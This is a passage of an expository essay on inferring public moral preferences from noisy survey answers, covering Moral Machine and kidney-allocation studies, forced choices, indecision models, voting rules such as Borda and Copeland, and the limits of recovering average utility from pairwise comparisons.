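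Most moral disagreement is probably within countries. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* analyzed questionnaires from 67 countries on four measures, including how important being moral is to people's identity and how widely their moral concern extends. Between 88% and 96% of the variation was among individuals, and the rest was between countries. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites similar results for values and personality traits, which vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. Questionnaire answers may not vary in the same way as votes on crash dilemmas, and measurement error inflates the individual share. Even so, a country's average probably omits most of the variation among its people.

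Pooling answers can hide disagreement, as an invented example shows. In one country, 60% of people have a weight of +1 on sparing the young, and 40% have a weight of −1. If everyone answers equally many questions in which the outcomes differ by one unit of that feature, 55% of the answers favor the young, and the pooled weight is 0.19. In a second country, everyone has a weight of 0.19. Both countries get the same model and cast the same vote, although the first is divided and everyone in the second is nearly indifferent.

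A researcher could distinguish the two countries using the original answers, because each visitor answered several questions. In the first country, some visitors would keep favoring the young and others the old. A hierarchical model would estimate a large variance between people there and almost none in the second country.

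## Inconsistent answers and forced choices

A researcher can tell a divided country from an indifferent one only by checking whether individual visitors keep favoring the same side. A model of one person also can't predict their answers if those answers change from one day to the next. The Moral Machine almost never showed a visitor the same dilemma twice, so researchers can't use its data to measure how often people's answers change. Researchers who study kidney allocation have repeated their questions on purpose.

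### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained about 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analyzed answers from 52 of the 82.

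Response stability measures consistency as the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who favors Patient A in eight sessions out of ten has a response stability of 80%. On the controversial comparisons, participants departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time, so average stability was between 82% and 90%. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable.

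These figures are well above chance, although the chance level for response stability is 62% rather than 50%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin in each of ten sessions would give their more frequent answer 6.2 times on average.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), ran five sessions with up to three days between them. Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20% of the time. People who complete three or more sessions are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the public may be less consistent than these participants.

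The problem also arises in dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which one death would save several people. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it," with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they rated the same actions again. The researchers had changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize.

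On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint. The rate was 8% for the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient to get organs for five others, and 20% for the gas leak. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most of these people weren't just making small shifts around the middle. Another 11% of ratings changed to or from "neither," an answer the Moral Machine doesn't allow.

Screening out a few erratic people wouldn't solve this problem. In the same study, 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, and only about 5% reversed more than two.

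The 14% is not directly comparable with the kidney figures. If someone gives the favored answer with probability p each time, a single answer departs from it with probability 1 − p, but two answers differ from each other with probability

2p(1 − p).

When p is 0.9, two answers differ 18% of the time, and when p is 0.82, they differ 30% of the time. If everyone is equally consistent, a reversal rate of 14% corresponds to a p of about 0.92. By this estimate, people were somewhat less consistent about the controversial kidney cases than about the gas leak and the surgeon.

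A Moral Machine visitor answers each dilemma only once. If all thirteen dilemmas in a session were as hard as the controversial kidney cases, the chance that a visitor gave their usual answer to every one would be between 8% (0.82¹³) and 25% (0.9¹³). Many of the website's dilemmas are easier than that, so the real figure is probably higher. But a model with more weights than answers can fit an unusual answer exactly, with no sign that it was unusual. These errors might still cancel out over a million voters.

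### Noisy answers or changing weights

The random utility model predicts some inconsistency. In the 2017 voting system, the chance that someone picks the higher-scoring outcome is Φ(score gap), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so answers should be less stable when the gap is smaller. An answer that someone gives 90% of the time corresponds to a gap of 1.28, and one that someone gives 82% of the time corresponds to a gap of 0.92.

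The kidney studies fit this pattern. Both link unstable answers to comparisons that participants found difficult, and Boerstler and colleagues found that unstable answers also took longer. If most of the instability came from people clicking without reading, we would expect unstable answers to be quicker.

The model can't account for a change in the weights themselves. Researchers check for this by fitting a separate model to each session and seeing whether the models agree. They call this agreement model stability. In their paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues report that many participants in the ten-session kidney study had noticeably different weights in different sessions.

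Some of that difference must be chance. Suppose someone's weight on one feature stays fixed at 0.84, and each day they answer 60 questions in which the patients differ by one unit of that feature. The difference between the fitted weights from two days would still have a standard deviation of about 0.26. With several features and the same 60 answers, the fitted weights would usually vary more. A shift from 0.84 to 1.1 is therefore no evidence that the person's values have changed.

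Predictions over time give better evidence. *Moral Change or Noise?* found that models predicted unstable people less accurately, and that their error grew in later sessions for the least stable participants. Constant random noise would make the fifth session as hard to predict as the third, so either these participants' views were changing or they were answering with less care as the study went on.

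Changes in a person's answers between sessions also affect estimates of how much people disagree with each other. Baharav and colleagues found an average angle of 57 degrees between the weight vectors of 404 voters on kidney allocation, who are probably the same 404 people. Weight vectors fitted to different sessions from one person would also differ somewhat in direction, so part of the 57 degrees may come from inconsistency within individuals.

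### Why people change their answers

The best prediction from inconsistent answers depends on why the answers changed. Suppose a participant favors Patient A in the first six sessions and Patient B in the last four. If the changes are random, the designer should use all ten answers and predict A, without much confidence. If the participant was still working out a view and settled on B, the last four answers are a better guide. If the participant got tired and began to take shortcuts, the first six are better.

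With enough answers, the weights might help distinguish these explanations. In some of Keswani and colleagues' simulations, simulated people dropped every feature except the one they cared about most, as someone might to save effort. Others began with a single feature and later took the rest into account, and others switched to unrelated weights. Fatigue should look like dropping features, and reflection more like adding them. But a thirteen-question session provides far too few answers to estimate the weights separately for its start and end.

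Interviews provide direct evidence that some people learn what they think as they answer. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. While explaining their reasoning, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's weekly working hours shouldn't matter, but then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

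Four interviewees also said they needed more information, which could change their initial judgment. Missing information may therefore be another source of inconsistency. If a profile lists a patient's two dependents without their ages, a participant might imagine toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, and could give different answers based on the same values.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results suggest that reasons don't explain most changes in moral judgment. They brought back 241 of their participants for a third round a week later. Judgments changed for good reasons should usually last, but the odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for someone who had already reversed on that dilemma. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first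 two rounds. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection predicted reversals weakly or not at all.

Most of the reversals look more like noise than reflection, though these tests have limits. People often misreport why they changed their minds, and one of the questionnaires was unreliable. Ratings also became slightly more stable, with the correlation between them rising from 0.66 across the first interval to 0.74 across the second. People may have been forming a view, or they may have remembered their last answers.

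The contrast with the interviews is understandable, because the interviewer kept asking for reasons, while the survey and the Moral Machine did not. A designer who wants considered judgments would probably have to ask people to explain their answers, which takes much longer than making thirteen choices.

Other people's opinions can also change an answer, even without any argument. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people two everyday disputes each, taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then gave both again a few steps later in the same session. In between, the control group selected topics for each dispute and saw nothing about other people's views. In that group, 5.3% of the judgments weakened, meaning the verdict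 changed or the person became less confident. When participants saw how Reddit users had split on the dispute, 15.9% weakened. Among people who had room to become more confident, the share who did so was also higher, at 25.9% compared with 8.6% in the control group.

This matters for any voting system that publishes its results. Later respondents would know how earlier ones voted, so their answers would no longer be independent evidence of what the public thinks.

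### An option to treat people equally

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that occurs every time it is asked. The Moral Machine always made visitors choose who would die, so someone who thought a car should ignore sex couldn't say so. A visitor who leaned slightly toward saving women could have favored them consistently in every session.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that people appeared to want cars to value some lives above others because this format forced them to choose. They surveyed people about general policies, one contrast at a time, and added an option to treat the two groups equally. According to Fleischfresser's *How morally egalitarian are we?*, 87.7% of their respondents saved women over men when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every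 contrast except whether to save more lives or fewer.

Bigman and Gray compare this with a hypothetical Moral Machine that makes people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but nobody would take them as evidence that the public wants racist cars.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording matters. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds admirable, but the same policy could be described as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. The concern is reasonable, because a direct question about policy may partly measure how people like to come across. In UNC Endeavors' *Machine Morality* (2020), Bigman says that people in the new study came across as more "reasonable, moral, and nice."

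The reply also included evidence from the Moral Machine that avoided this wording. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors who agreed to explain their choices saw nine sliders, one for each dimension of the experiment. Each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's answers, and the visitor could move it toward either side or to the middle. According to Fleischfresser, the results showed a preference for unequal treatment on four dimensions (humans over animals, more lives over fewer, young over old, and lawful over unlawful) and for equal treatment on sex, fitness, social status, and whether the people were pedestrians or passengers.

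People tend to leave a slider where they find it, which would favor whatever the forced choices had implied. But a visitor who had answered the two dilemmas about fitness in opposite ways might have found the fitness slider already near the middle. Also, only visitors who volunteered for an extra page saw the sliders.

Even so, results from both methods favor saving more lives and treating people equally regardless of sex, fitness and status. They differ on age and obeying the law. The 2017 voting system had separate weights for men and women, athletes and large people, and executives and homeless people. On status, even the Moral Machine's slider data favored equal treatment, yet the system selected the option that killed a homeless person rather than someone with a home.

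Averaging people's weights can override a majority who want equal treatment by sex, even if each of them has a weight of zero on it. Suppose that 97.9% of voters have a weight of zero on sparing women and the other 2.1% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.021. In a dilemma that differs only by sex, the system picks the option with the higher score however small the gap, so it would spare the women every time. A weight of zero counts as having no opinion, although most of these voters have a definite opinion that sex shouldn't matter. To respect that opinion, the designer would have to remove the feature or ignore gaps below some threshold.

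However, people who choose equal treatment may not be firmly committed to it. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), 217 students decided whether a self-driving car should swerve, stay on course or choose at random, then decided again after a ten-minute discussion in groups of three. About 20.5% changed their choice. Those who had first chosen the random option were the most likely to change, though the estimate is very uncertain. Every group had a discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of persuasion from the changes that occur when people simply answer the same question twice.

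### Torn, indifferent or unwilling to choose

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether declining to choose between two patients should be treated as a tie. It used 15 comparisons of kidney patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

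If coin flippers have no preference, one could recover the forced result from the first group's answers by dropping the coin flips or by counting each as half a vote for each patient. The table compares the results of both methods with those of the group that had to choose. The "favored patient" is the one who got more votes.

| | Votes with a coin option (favored patient, other patient, coin) | Favored patient's share, coin flips dropped | Favored patient's share, coin flips split | Favored patient's share, forced choice |
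|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 581, 74, 275 | 89% | 77% | 83% |
| Question 5 | 37, 0, 25 | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Question 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 81% | 64% | 90% |

Neither method works, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both statistically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the overall figures imply that about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the favored patient under a forced choice. So the people who flipped a coin leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. The lean also varied by question, with the same calculation giving about 63% for question 5 and 97% for question 10, although single questions have too few votes for precise estimates.

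Question 10 shows how misleading a forced choice can be. More than half of the people who could flip a coin did so, yet 90% of those who had to choose picked the same patient. The formula from the 2017 system would turn that 90% into a score gap of 1.28, a strong preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar case in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin. They apparently notice the difference but don't think it should decide who gets a kidney.

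Forcing a choice didn't change which patient got more votes on any of the 15 questions, so a system that has to name a patient would have named the same one either way. But a hospital could also hold a lottery. If a coin flip counts as a separate option, it wins question 10 by 35 votes to 22.

People decline to choose for different reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues turned several of them into models. Each possible answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Write u(i) and u(j) for the values of the two patients to the person answering, and λ for a threshold that varies from person to person. In one model, people flip a coin when the patients are too close:

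- score for patient i: u(i) − u(j)
- score for patient j: u(j) − u(i)
- score for the coin: λ

In another, they flip a coin when both patients have such strong claims that they don't want to turn either away:

- score for patient i: u(i)
- score for patient j: u(j)
- score for the coin: 2 × min(u(i), u(j)) − λ

With a threshold of 1 in the closeness model and 4 in the strong-claims model, each model gives a 58% chance of a coin flip when both patients have a value of 5. When both have a value of 0, the closeness model still gives 58%, but the strong-claims model gives 1%. If people can't choose a coin flip, both models predict an even split in either case, so the forced answers would look identical.

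In three further models, people choose at random in the first when both options are unattractive, in the second when the gap between the options is large, and in the third when neither patient is better by some margin on every feature. The third model was meant to capture conflict between a patient's good and bad points.

In a second survey with 40 comparisons per person, the researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin, 106 did so at least once. No single model fitted everyone best. Among those 106 people, a neural network was the best fit for 30, the closeness model for 29, the strong-claims model for 22, and the standard model, which has no special account of indecision, for only 5. The conflict model was not the best fit for anyone.

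These differences are small, though. On new answers, the closeness model typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing among the three options. A designer couldn't reliably tell from only 20 answers why a particular person had flipped the coin. The conflict model may also have failed mainly because its definition is so demanding, since few people would insist that a patient be better on every feature before choosing.

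The interviews suggest that conflict is fairly common. In one comparison, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and a patient with none would gain 20. One interviewee called the choice really difficult and chose the patient who would gain more years "in a spot of indecisiveness." Another gave the kidney to the patient with a dependent but added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A third thought that the good and bad points canceled out and decided by time on the waiting list. A pairwise comparison would record all three choices as ordinary votes, with no sign of the conflict.

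Flanigan and Si searched these interviews for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, self-correction and discomfort with the choice. They argue that people experience indecision in pairwise comparisons and can report it. Their model distinguishes indifference, where the choice has little moral importance, from conflict, where it has a great deal and neither option is clearly better. In either case, a forced answer makes the person seem to endorse a decision rule they may only have tolerated.

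A follow-up question could help to tell whether someone is indifferent or torn. Suppose someone can't choose between the parent who would gain 10 years and the other patient who would gain 20. The researcher could raise the 20 to 21. If the person was indifferent, the extra year should settle it. Someone who is torn between a child's need for a parent and the other patient's extra decade of life will probably find the choice as hard as before.

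Indifference and conflict also call for different treatment. Flanigan and Si suggest that a decision rule has room to change where a person is indifferent, so a designer could defer to people who care more. When a person is conflicted, any rule will override something they value. A lottery or a committee decision might be acceptable in those cases. Most of the kidney interviewees wanted people to keep significant oversight of the system. However, some people might report conflict just to avoid responsibility for a hard decision, and a system that passed every such case to a committee might automate very little.

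## Whether errors cancel when the votes are counted

A vote can produce the right winner even if many ballots are wrong, as long as mistakes in one direction roughly offset mistakes in the other. Noothigattu and colleagues relied on this when they argued that much of the noise in individual models cancels when the votes are combined. Their simulations partly support this. With 40 simulated voters who each answered 30 comparisons, the fitted models led to the same winner as the true weights 89.3% of the time, rising to 94.9% with 100 comparisons each. Both figures were lower in simulations with fewer voters.

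However, every simulated voter had the same kind of random noise. Real errors may be more common on one side of a question than the other.

### Equal errors on both sides

If both sides make errors at the same rate, the errors don't cancel completely, because the larger side has more votes to lose. Suppose that 60% of people favor option A, 40% favor option B, and 15% of each side vote for the other option by mistake. Participants in the kidney studies changed their answers to controversial comparisons at about this rate. A loses 9 percentage points (15% of 60) and gains 6 (15% of 40), so its measured support is 57%.

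If true support is s and the error rate is f, then

measured support = ½ + (1 − 2f)(s − ½).

If 15% of votes are wrong, A's lead over 50% shrinks to 70% of its true size. The lead can't become a deficit unless more than half of the votes are wrong, so with enough voters the option most voters favor still wins. Because the measured lead is smaller, identifying the winner with the same confidence takes about twice as many voters, which a website with more than a million visitors can easily provide.

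The totals are still wrong, which matters when a decision depends on the size of the majority. If a hospital changed its kidney policy only with two-thirds support, a proposal with 70% true support would be counted as having 64% and would fail.

### More errors on one side

Suppose that 55% of people favor A, but 30% of the ballots from A's supporters go to B by mistake, while only 5% of the ballots from B's supporters go to A. A then gets 38.5% of the vote from its own supporters and about 2% from B's, or about 41% in total, so B wins even though most people favor A. At these error rates, A wins only if more than 69% of people favor it.

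Adding voters makes this worse. The table shows how often a vote among randomly chosen people would pick the option that the majority favors.

| Number of voters | 60% support, 15% errors on both sides | 55% support, 30% and 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 26% |
| 101 | 92% | 3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Error rates like these could arise without carelessness. In the random utility model behind the 2017 system, someone gives the less-favored answer 30% of the time when the score gap is 0.52, and 5% of the time when it is 1.64. The example therefore describes a majority with weak preferences and a minority with strong ones, with the same amount of noise in everyone's answers.

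A little direct evidence suggests that weaker preferences are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants compared pairs of responses and repeated the task three days later. They favored the same response again in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had first rated it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (74%) when they had rated it much better. The difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, and the task did not involve moral dilemmas.

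Economists face the same problem when they infer what a population wants from noisy decisions. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models each person's preference as the population mean plus a personal deviation, and allows the noise to be correlated with that deviation. It then considers the stronger assumption that preferences and noise are independent, which restricts the patterns of group behavior the model can produce. But the majority can still lose a vote when noise is independent of preference. In the 55% example, both sides have identical noise, and their error rates differ only because one side's preferences are weaker.

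Fitted models can add errors that are even more lopsided. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the system mispredicted 1% of the people who favored the young and 95% of those who favored the old. These errors exaggerated the majority's lead, so they didn't change the winner within that group. They could change it in an electorate with several groups. Suppose 60% of voters live in a country where 55% of people would spare the young, and the other 40% live in a country where 10% would. Overall, 37% of voters would spare the young. If the system predicts that everyone gives their own country's majority answer, that figure rises to 60%, because everyone in the larger country is counted as sparing the young.

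Errors that every model shares don't cancel. For example, a length penalty can give every model the same wrong estimate for a feature that nobody was asked about in isolation. Models can also share an error because certain kinds of people chose to take part.

A researcher who knew the two error rates could correct the total. In the 55% example, the calculation is

(0.4075 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.55.

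To estimate the error rates, the researcher would have to ask people the same question at least three times. The three unknowns are the true support and the error rate on each side. Two answers per person provide only two independent numbers, how many people choose A both times and how many change their answer. A third answer provides the missing number if everyone on a side has the same error rate.

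### Borda count and prediction errors

With more than two options, the voting rule also affects whether errors change the result. A food bank, for instance, may have to choose which of many organizations gets a donation. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for voting rules that would probably give the same result on predicted ballots as on people's true ones.

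They represented prediction errors with the Mallows model. Each voter has a true ranking of the options, and the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

φ^d,

where d is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, each additional misordered pair halves the probability. Counting errors by pairs suits models that learn from pairwise comparisons. Each voter has a separate Mallows model centered on their own ranking, so the voters can disagree about what is right as well as being hard to predict.

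Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is robust to these errors, but that a large family of other rules, called pairwise-majority consistent rules, is not. If the majority's choices between each pair of options fit together into a ranking, these rules must return that ranking. One example is Copeland's rule, which orders options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

An invented example with three options shows why the two kinds of rule differ. Suppose that 55% of voters rank the options a, b, c and 45% rank them b, c, a, and that φ is 0.5. For each voter, the model correctly orders two options that are neighbors in the voter's ranking 67% of the time, and the first and last options 76% of the time.

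| | True ballots | Predicted ballots, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who rank a above b | 55% | 47% |
| Voters who rank a above c | 55% | 57% |
| Voters who rank b above c | 100% | 67% |
| Borda points per voter for a, b and c | 1.10, 1.45, 0.45 | 1.04, 1.19, 0.76 |

Option a beats both other options head to head on the true ballots but loses to b on the predicted ones. The 55% of voters who favor a over b rank the two next to each other, and the model reverses that pair for 33% of them. The other voters rank b first and a last, so the model reverses the pair for only 24% of them. This difference in error rates is enough to overturn a's majority. With ten thousand voters, a pairwise-majority rule would almost certainly change its winner from a to b.

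Option b wins the Borda count both times. A voter's true ballot gives the three options 2, 1 and 0 points. After prediction errors, they get 1.43, 1 and 0.57 points on average. The steps between them are smaller but still equal, so the errors move all the Borda scores toward 1 by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

With four options, the steps are slightly unequal (0.50, 0.52 and 0.50 for the same φ), so errors could reverse a very small lead, as could chance variation when there are few voters. The guarantee therefore depends on the size of the lead. According to the blog post *Statistical foundations of virtual democracy* (2019), a mistake is very unlikely if the gap between two options' average Borda scores is proportional to the number of options.

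Pairwise-majority rules do much better when there is a single right answer. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah studied votes that are all noisy estimates of the same true ranking. Under Mallows noise, each voter is more likely than not to order any given pair correctly, so the majority is usually right. They proved that the number of votes these rules need to recover that ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and that no rule can do fundamentally better. This model doesn't fit people who disagree about whether age should affect who gets a kidney, unless they disagree only because some of them are mistaken about a moral truth.

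Kahng and colleagues' experiments further supported the robustness of the Borda count. Other simulations gave more favorable results for rival rules. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared how well five rules kept the same winner when ballots changed at random. It generated 500 elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates at each of 16 levels of disagreement. When the ballots were scattered around one central ranking, Borda and Copeland were the most robust and plurality was the least. The paper suggests that rules do better when they use the whole ballot, since a rule that looks only at first places can miss a strong contender.

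This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that pairwise-majority rules fail for some electorates. The simulated voters shared a central ranking, which is close to the situation where such rules work well. The food donation voters seem to disagree more, judging by the wide angles between their weight vectors. The Borda count is probably safer for them, though with only 19 voters, chance errors could still change a close result.

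The theorem doesn't help when a car can only swerve or stay on course. With two options, the Borda count is just a majority vote. Under the Mallows model, the two sides would have equal error rates and the errors would do little harm, but the equal rates are an assumption. The model's errors depend on where options stand in a voter's ranking, not on how strongly the voter feels or whether the voter belongs to a minority that the system predicts badly.

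The Borda count also has a drawback unrelated to errors. In the example, b wins only because c is available. If c dropped out, a would win by 55% to 45%, although nobody had changed their mind about a and b. In kidney allocation, the presence of a third patient could decide which of two others gets the kidney, even if no voter ranks the third first.

A designer can end up with something like a Borda count without choosing one. One common method, the Bradley–Terry model, pools everyone's comparisons and uses the logistic choice rule to fit a single score to each option, as if all the answers came from one person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that this method ranks the options by how often people choose each one over a randomly drawn alternative, which is the same order the Borda count gives. The method tends to favor a compromise that no group strongly objects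 to over an option with narrow majority support.

The equivalence holds when comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each option any score. The country models in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* also pool people's answers, but each score must be a weighted sum of 24 features, so their rankings could differ from the Borda order.

### Vote share and average utility

A pooled model doesn't require a good model of any individual, so it would avoid the problem of having only about fourteen answers from each visitor. Whether it gives the right result depends on what the vote is supposed to measure, which could be how many people favor an option or how much better the option is for people on average.

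Suppose that 60% of people favor A by 2 logits and 40% favor B by 6. A logit is one unit of score gap under the logistic choice rule, so A's supporters choose A 88% of the time and B's supporters choose B 99.8% of the time. If everyone answers once, A gets about 53% of the choices. But the average score gap is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2,

so B has the higher average utility. A system that counted choices would pick A. The 2017 system, which averages the voters' weights, would pick B if it had estimated them accurately.

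A keeps its lead because choice rates barely change once a preference is strong. Someone who favors B by 3 logits already chooses it 95% of the time, and doubling the preference adds less than 5 percentage points. With two camps, the option chosen more often can have the lower average utility only if the camps differ in size.

In the earlier example with 55% support, counting choices had the opposite effect. The majority favored A by 0.52 and the minority favored B by 1.64, so B had the higher average utility, and it won the count. That result is an error if the majority should win, but a success if the goal is to maximize average utility. Counting noisy choices gives strong preferences more influence than weak ones, but less than in proportion to their strength, so the winner can be wrong by either standard.

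When Feffer and colleagues studied how averaging affects minorities, they had data only on which option each person preferred, not how strongly. They therefore compared how often each group got its way when the groups disagreed. By that standard, a group that wins many trivial disputes and loses a few important ones looks well treated.

Researchers use distortion to measure how much average utility a system can lose by relying on choices. Distortion is the average utility of the best option divided by that of the chosen option, in the worst case. A distortion of 3 means that the chosen option always provides at least a third of the best available average utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that if people vote according to the logistic rule, the distortion of Borda and Copeland stays below a fixed limit, however many options there are. So Copeland also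 offers some protection for average utility, although Borda handles prediction errors better.

The limit depends on how closely people's choices follow their utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes ways of training language models on pooled comparisons from people with different values. The standard method trains the model to score well on one pooled scale. In the simplest setting, its distortion grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for behavior that would at least tie in a head-to-head vote against any other behavior. Its distortion is about half the standard method's minimum, and the paper proves that no method can have lower worst-case distortion.

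Some noise is therefore useful, since people's occasional answers in the other direction show how strong their preferences are.

### What one or two answers per person reveal

Estimating the strength of people's preferences usually takes more than one answer from each person. If everyone in the example answers once, a researcher learns only that 53% chose A, and the table shows two other populations that would give the same result.

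| Population | Choose A when asked once | Change their answer when asked twice | Average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% favor A by 2, 40% favor B by 6 | 53% | 13% | −1.2 |
| Everyone favors A by 0.12 | 53% | 50% | +0.12 |
| 52% favor A by 2.78, 48% favor B by 2.44 | 53% | 13% | +0.28 |

If each person answered only once, nobody could tell these populations apart, however many people answered. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that average utility cannot be recovered when each person makes only one comparison.

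*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that when data don't record who gave which answer, no method can reliably learn from them how the options rank by average utility. In one of the paper's constructed examples, two equally common types of people together choose one option over each alternative two-thirds of the time. Several different sets of hidden utilities produce this same result, so they can't be told apart from the data.

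These results seem to contradict Ge and colleagues, who proved that one comparison per voter can identify the population's average weight vector. In their model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, so the average weight vector determines every option's average utility and which option has the highest.

The difference is mostly in how average utility is defined. Ge and colleagues give every voter's weight vector a length of 1, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change how that person ranks the options. One voter can still care more than another about a particular dilemma, if their weights point more directly at the features in dispute, but no voter can care more about everything. With a single feature, the example would become 60% of people with a weight of +1 and 40% with a weight of −1, so the average would be +0.2 and A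 would win. In the impossibility results, one person can have much stronger preferences than another, which can't be detected from a single answer.

Ge and colleagues also assume that answers are noiseless and that utilities follow from shared features, so different voters' answers to different questions together determine the average. The other papers do not assume that utilities follow from shared features, so an answer about one pair of options may not help with another pair.

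The Moral Machine data don't clearly fit either case. They describe outcomes by features, but people's answers were noisy and the questions didn't cover every direction as the theorem requires. To justify an estimate of the average visitor's weights with the theorem, a researcher would also have to assume that everyone's values have the same overall strength. The 2017 system instead let that strength vary from person to person and estimated it from too few answers.

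Knowing the average view is enough to choose one option, but choosing several that together represent different groups, as when electing a committee, requires knowing how views are distributed. In the model with unit lengths, two comparisons from each voter identify that distribution, but only if the researcher knows which comparisons came from the same person. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a result by Tatli and colleagues that the full set of rankings in a population can't be recovered from pooled comparisons, even when the totals are exact.

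Pooling votes can hide differences in how people rank policies. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three policies a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In another, half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. Every pairwise vote is a 50–50 tie in both populations, yet b is nobody's first choice in the first and half the people's first choice in the second. Two answers from the same person would be enough to tell the populations apart, because people who prefer a to b also prefer b to c in the first population but prefer c to b in the second.

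### Repeating a question to measure strength

When strength does vary, asking each person the same question several times can recover average utility. In the table of three populations, a second answer identifies the population where everyone is nearly indifferent, because half of its members would change their answers. It doesn't separate the other two, although B has the higher average utility in one and A in the other. A third answer would separate them, because 41% of people in the original population would choose A all three times, compared with about 44% in the last one.

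*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, published in October 2026, works out how many repetitions are needed in general. Its researchers consider people with different preferences who compare AI models on different tasks. Each combination of a person and a task gets one pair of models, and the person compares that pair repeatedly. To rank the models by average utility, the number of repetitions has to grow in proportion to

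log(1/Δ)

in the worst case, where Δ measures how small a difference in average utility the ranking has to detect. That many repetitions are also enough. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the number. If the number of repetitions can vary from case to case, a constant number is enough on average.

This result is encouraging for projects that can question the same people repeatedly. The kidney researchers did so for up to ten sessions, so their data could in principle support an estimate of average utility for the repeated comparisons. Other projects have much less data of this kind. The October paper mentions a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes on AI systems from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user. Moral Machine visitors each gave more answers, but almost never to the same dilemma twice.

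The repeated answers also have to be independent. Someone who is asked the same question three times in a row will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. A weak preference would then look like a strong one. Spacing the questions over several days reduces this problem but gives people time to change their views.

Strong preferences are especially hard to measure. In the example, A and B have equal average utility if the minority favors B by exactly 3 logits, because 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3. Someone who favors B by 3 logits would choose A about once in 21 answers, and someone who favors it by 6 would choose A about once in 400. After ten questions, 62% of the first group and 98% of the second would have chosen B every time. The right decision therefore depends on how often the minority chooses A, which most of its members may never do during the study. Combining many people's repeated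 answers makes the estimate more precise, but a few careless clicks could make the minority's preferences look much weaker than they are.

Even perfect measurements of these frequencies would leave one problem. A logit measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in a person's answers. B's supporters might care no more about the outcome than A's supporters do, but answer with a third of the noise. They would then also appear to favor B by 6 logits. With both groups on the same scale, the average would be

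0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4,

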